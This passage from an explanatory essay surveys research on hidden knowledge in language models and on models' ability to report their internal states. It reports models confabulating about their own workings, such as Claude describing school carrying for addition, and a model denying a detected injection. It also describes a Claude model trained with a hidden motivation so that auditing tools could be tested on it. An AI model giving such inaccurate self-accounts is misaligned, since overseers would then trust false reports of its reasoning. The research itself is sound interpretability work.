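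Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and trained a probe to give each text a probability of being true. They had no labels, so they used two requirements instead. The probabilities p₁ (for "Yes") and p₂ (for "No") should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero. For each question, the training minimises

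(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

| p₁ | p₂ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

On ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues moved the models' cut-off so that half of the answers fell on each side, the models' accuracy rose to 67.2%. More than half of the apparent gap therefore came from bias toward one answer, as with the model that always answered YES.

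Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. This is good evidence that hidden states can contain a correct answer when the output is wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet both requirements perfectly, so a probe that meets them may not have found truth. For example, a probe could set p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0 for questions with an even number of words, and do the reverse for all others. Its total would be zero every time, although the number of words has nothing to do with truth.

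The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training might still tend to find the one for truth, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes it finds. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, and many separated the two added words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

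Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent in the hidden states. For a simple set of questions, this may be truth, but it could just as well be what a certain person believes. The difference would matter most for questions without known answers, because nobody could check which of the two the probe had found. Labelled probes largely avoid this problem because the labels specify what to look for, but they can be trained and tested only on questions with known answers.

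### Do wider models have more hidden knowledge?

The gaps in Gekhman and colleagues' three models do not increase with model width, although one would expect them to if extra dimensions gave a model hidden knowledge. They report the gaps for Gemma and Llama, and the average of 40% across the three models implies a gap of about 49% for Mistral.

| Model | Width | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 57% |
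| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | about 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 14% |

The narrowest model has the largest gap, and the two models of equal width have very different gaps. The gap also depends on how the researchers read the outputs. At the same width of 4,096, Llama's gap would be considerably larger if they had not asked the model to judge proposed answers.

The Qwen3 models Villuri and colleagues tested are easier to compare because they come from one family. The last column is the difference between the probe and the model's own margins, which the researchers calculated before rounding.

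| Model | Width | AUC of margins | AUC of probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

Here the gap shrinks as the width grows. This doesn't show that width reduces hidden knowledge, because the wider models also have far more parameters, and the gap has to be small when both scores are close to 1.

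Three models per study are too few to settle what causes the gap. Gemma differs from Llama and Mistral in its training data, has 42 layers instead of 32, and received a different prompt because the original one did not work well with it. To isolate the effect of width, researchers would have to train several models of different widths on the same text, giving the wider ones fewer layers so that all have the same number of parameters, and then measure K for each.

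## Whether a model can report what its vectors contain

In the studies of hidden knowledge, researchers trained probes to extract information from the hidden states. The popular claim requires the model itself to read its vectors and describe what they contain. Models can sometimes do this for a small part of their hidden states. They also give fluent, confident descriptions of their own workings that are wrong.

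### Asking for a deeper dimension

A standard transformer has no setting that makes it answer from a deeper or higher dimension, as some users ask chatbots to do. Whether it is writing a recipe or a prophecy, GPT-3 passes every token's vector through all 96 layers and computes every logit as a sum of 12,288 products, one for each coordinate of the last hidden state.

The request still has an effect, because its tokens become part of the input and change later hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model counted to five while its hidden states, according to a method explained below, also represented words such as "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness". The request introduced the concept of introspection, which the model represented in the same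 coordinates it would have used for counting alone. A request for higher dimensions presumably introduces concepts from writing about higher dimensions in the same way.

A model can also write about its dimensions by drawing on the many texts about language models. Ordinary training rewards the prediction of text, and people who rate a chatbot's replies cannot see its vectors, so neither the training nor the ratings do much to make such descriptions accurate. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that people cannot tell from conversation alone whether a model is genuinely introspecting or confabulating, meaning unwittingly inventing an account.

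A stronger argument applies to single coordinates. Suppose a user asks a model for the current value of coordinate 5. A programmer can rotate all of the model's hidden states without changing any logit, as an earlier section explained. The model would therefore give the same answer before and after the rotation, although the value of coordinate 5 would have changed, so the answer can be right in at most one of the two cases. This argument doesn't apply to concepts, because a hidden state that represents lightning still represents it after the rotation, and a model could in principle report that.

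### Claude's explanation of its own addition

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at roughly 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

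Anthropic later invited outside experts to comment on the work by Gurnee and colleagues. In one response, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite the addition study as a case where a model's verbal report has little to do with how it reached its result (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They compare this to human confabulation, as in experiments on choice blindness, where people readily explain why they picked a photograph they had actually rejected.

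Claude's answer was correct, and its explanation is a good description of how people add, so a user would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Claude probably learned it from the many textbooks that teach the carrying method, while the model's actual method developed in training without anyone describing it.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

To test a model's reports about its hidden states, researchers need to know what those states contain before they ask. Lindsey therefore inserted known content into them. Anthropic first published these experiments in October 2025, with a summary called *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

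In a typical version, researchers record the model's hidden state after a prompt such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtract the average for 100 other concepts. They then add a multiple of the resulting vector to the hidden states while the model reads a new prompt. In this prompt, they tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half of the trials, and they ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.

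Lindsey found that models could sometimes notice an injected concept and name it. They usually failed, and *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) puts the accuracy of the best untrained models at about 20%. False alarms seem rare. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts.

Suppose a model detects 20 of 100 injections and gives no false alarms in 100 trials without one. All 20 of its positive reports are correct, so in this test a positive report is good evidence of an injection. But 80 of its 180 denials are wrong, which makes a denial very weak evidence that nothing was injected. The low false-alarm rate may not hold in conversations where a user has spent weeks encouraging the model to find something.

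Models may also have more information about an injection than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied the injection in its replies while its intermediate hidden states contained clear signs of detecting it, though these signs faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Identifying the concept remained difficult. The mutual information between nine injected concepts and those recovered from the model rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give 3.17 bits.

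In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on large open models and found that the models could detect something unusual but not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The popular claim requires models to identify the disturbance, because detecting one reveals nothing about what the vectors contain.

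Training can improve the reports considerably. *Training Introspective Behavior* describes a model that reached 85% accuracy with no false alarms after fine-tuning on the task. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, also seems to matter. Macar and colleagues found that detection is strongest when a model plays the assistant character it learned in that stage, and they conclude that post-training largely brings out the ability. Neither fine-tuning nor post-training normally changes a model's width.

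### The Jacobian lens

An injected vector is an artificial disturbance, and a model that notices one might still be unable to report its ordinary hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of those states that a model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Take the hidden state at one position after a certain layer, and change one coordinate very slightly.
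2. Measure how much each coordinate of the final hidden state changes, at that position and at all later ones.
3. Do this for all d coordinates. For each pair of positions, the ratios of change form a table of d × d numbers, called the Jacobian.
4. Average the tables over many positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for the layer.
5. To read a hidden state, multiply it by J, rescale it as the model normally would, and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

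A program computes the Jacobian using calculus instead of trying each small change. An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the unembedding matrix directly to the intermediate hidden state.

In the toy model, the hidden state at "cat" in "the cat" is (1, 2, −0.5) before the feed-forward part. One neuron then adds (−1.5, −1, 1.5) times the first coordinate when that coordinate is positive. While the neuron is active, raising the first coordinate by 0.01 changes the final state by (−0.005, −0.01, 0.015). While it is inactive, only the first coordinate changes, by 0.01. If the neuron is active in half of the sample texts, the average change is (0.0025, −0.005, 0.0075). Changes to the other two coordinates pass through unaltered, so multiplying (1, 2, −0.5) by the average Jacobian gives (0.25, 1.5, 0.25).

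| Token | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Actual final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| cat | 4.5 | 2.75 | 1 |
| sat | 0 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| down | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Jacobian lens moves "sat" up to second place before the model has computed it as the next token. It doesn't predict the output exactly, because it averages over texts in which the neuron behaves differently. This averaging is deliberate, because it keeps the words that a hidden state tends to lead to and plays down effects specific to one text.

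*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first from layer 22 to 24, and then showed "legs" and "claws".

### The J-space

The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than coordinates, so a sum of enough of these directions could probably reproduce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues limit each sum to a few directions, usually no more than 25, and call the set of vectors these sums can produce the J-space. A vector in the J-space has the same d coordinates as any other hidden state, so the J-space adds no dimensions.

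The J-space part of hidden states accounts for at most 10% of their variance, a measure of how much they differ from one another. For vectors that represent a particular concept, the median share is 6% to 7%. The J-space can also hold only a few unrelated ideas at once. When Claude read a list of random words, only about six of the words read so far were present there at any one time.

To test whether this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts within it. If a hidden state has 4 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", the swap gives it 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant" and leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. After this swap, Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 6 instead of 8. Neither "spider" nor "ant" appeared in the prompt or the answer. On 50 prompts that relied on an unstated concept in this way, swaps produced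 the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the "spider" direction took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some of "8" and that swapping it simply replaces the answer.

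Gurnee and colleagues then compared the J-space part of a concept with the rest of it. In the naming test, the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and names it. A swap counts as successful if the new item is among the five most probable outputs. The reasoning test uses 90 prompts like the one about spiders, and the new answer has to be the most probable output.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming | Reasoning |
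|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Rest, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The rest of the concept accounts for most of the variance but has much less effect, and most of that effect disappears when it can't pass through the J-space. Success in the naming test is partly guaranteed by the method, because the lens selects directions by their influence on output tokens. The reasoning result is more informative, because the model never had to name the intermediate step.

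The J-space is also involved in reports of injected concepts. Gurnee and colleagues injected the lens direction for "lightning" while the model read the prompt. The model named lightning when it reached the point of saying what the thought was about, but didn't insert the word earlier in its reply. It named the injected concept in most trials. When the researchers injected nothing but made the model begin its reply by claiming to have detected something, its most likely guess was "elephant". That word was already prominent in the J-space while the model read the question, so even a baseless claim can draw on the model's hidden states.

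### What still works without it

A model can use information that it does not report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, Claude answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so its writing relied on information that the change to the J-space had not affected.

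Line lengths are a similar case. Claude tracks them to decide where to break a line. When Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a text with line breaks, the lens found no numbers in the J-space. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

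This may help explain the addition example. A model can report that a line has 46 characters but not how it counted them, just as it can give the sum of 36 and 59 without describing how it added them.

Gurnee and colleagues also blocked the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding answers in a text and judging whether a review was positive. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, probably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

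Blocking the J-space also made Claude's writing about its own experience more mechanical, though still fluent. The same happened when it described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support a less mechanical style of writing in general, and its involvement does not make Claude's statements about itself accurate.

### Comments and a partial replication

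Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study. It holds that people are conscious of information when it enters a "global workspace" that makes it available to many otherwise separate processes in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space result a landmark because it gives researchers a version of the theory they can test mechanism by mechanism. They are most interested in the fact that the J-space developed in training without anyone designing it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

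Dehaene and Naccache also stress that language models differ from brains, including by lacking a body and lasting memories of past conversations. They see good evidence that information is made widely available inside a model, but only preliminary signs that a model monitors its own processing. A model would need that monitoring to describe its own vectors accurately.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to replicate the study with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Alibaba model. In his commentary, he reports that swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model said it was thinking of. He also reports that the translation experiments worked but the rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed. For facts with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so this test could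 not confirm that Qwen reasons through that concept. Nanda says experimental errors or the weaker model may explain why the replication only partly worked.

He is nonetheless convinced that models keep intermediate results in a form that many of their parts can use. He expects the lens to miss some of these results and to produce many false positives, partly because it can only name concepts that have their own token. Gurnee and colleagues also found readings they couldn't interpret, and little of any kind in the first third of the layers.

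Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for whole phrases. Nanda's group noticed that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognised the pun. After the group steered the hidden states away from these tokens, the model recommended boiled eggs as a healthy breakfast. This preliminary result comes from a few selected prompts, but it illustrates content that a user would not see in the reply. That content concerns how to interpret a sentence, which is hardly knowledge inaccessible to humans.

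### Translating hidden states into sentences

The Jacobian lens produces lists of words, while a natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, which uses three copies of a language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the hidden states. The second, the verbalizer, receives one hidden state and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and computes an estimate of the original hidden state. Training rewards the verbalizer and reconstructor when the estimate is close to the original.

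Descriptions of hidden states are checked by reconstruction because nobody has a correct description to compare them with. A vague description such as "a text about animals" fits a huge number of hidden states, so the reconstructor could not recover a particular one from it. A chatbot's ordinary descriptions of itself are not tested this way.

But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the description is true. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method sometimes invents details. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Because the score depends on the whole vector, a false detail could improve the score if it brings the reconstruction closer to the original. If a hidden state represents clothing, for instance, mentioning the wrong jacket may produce a better reconstruction than mentioning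 no clothes.

A false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can check against the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them.

The method has also been tested on a case with a known answer. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor with access to the descriptions identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without the data used to implant it. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, so the descriptions contained useful information.

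### When a self-report counts as evidence

A model's report about its hidden states counts as evidence when an intervention or an independent reading of those states agrees with it. Detail alone is not enough, because the account of carrying the 1 was detailed but wrong.

In an intervention, researchers change the hidden states in a known way and test whether the model's report changes to match. They also need trials without a change, to count false alarms, and trials with other concepts, in case the model's usual guess, such as "apple", happens to be correct. Finally, they need to check, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "lightning", that the change does not simply make the model produce a certain word everywhere.

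An independent reading uses the hidden states themselves, for example through a probe, the Jacobian lens or a natural language autoencoder. Asking the chatbot again, or asking a second chatbot to judge the first one's account, is not an independent check, because all the answers can come from the same writing about language models. Two readings from hidden states may also share errors. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders to agree to some extent simply because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space.

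Outsiders can do both tests on an open model but neither on ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps its hidden states private.

A test can provide evidence that a model's report depends on its hidden states, but not that the report's claims about the world are true. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that its vectors reveal the world to be a simulation. Researchers might find "simulation" in its J-space, replace it with "dream", and see the chatbot claim that the world is a dream. This would confirm that the chatbot's statement depended on a concept in its hidden states, but that concept could have come from the user's question.
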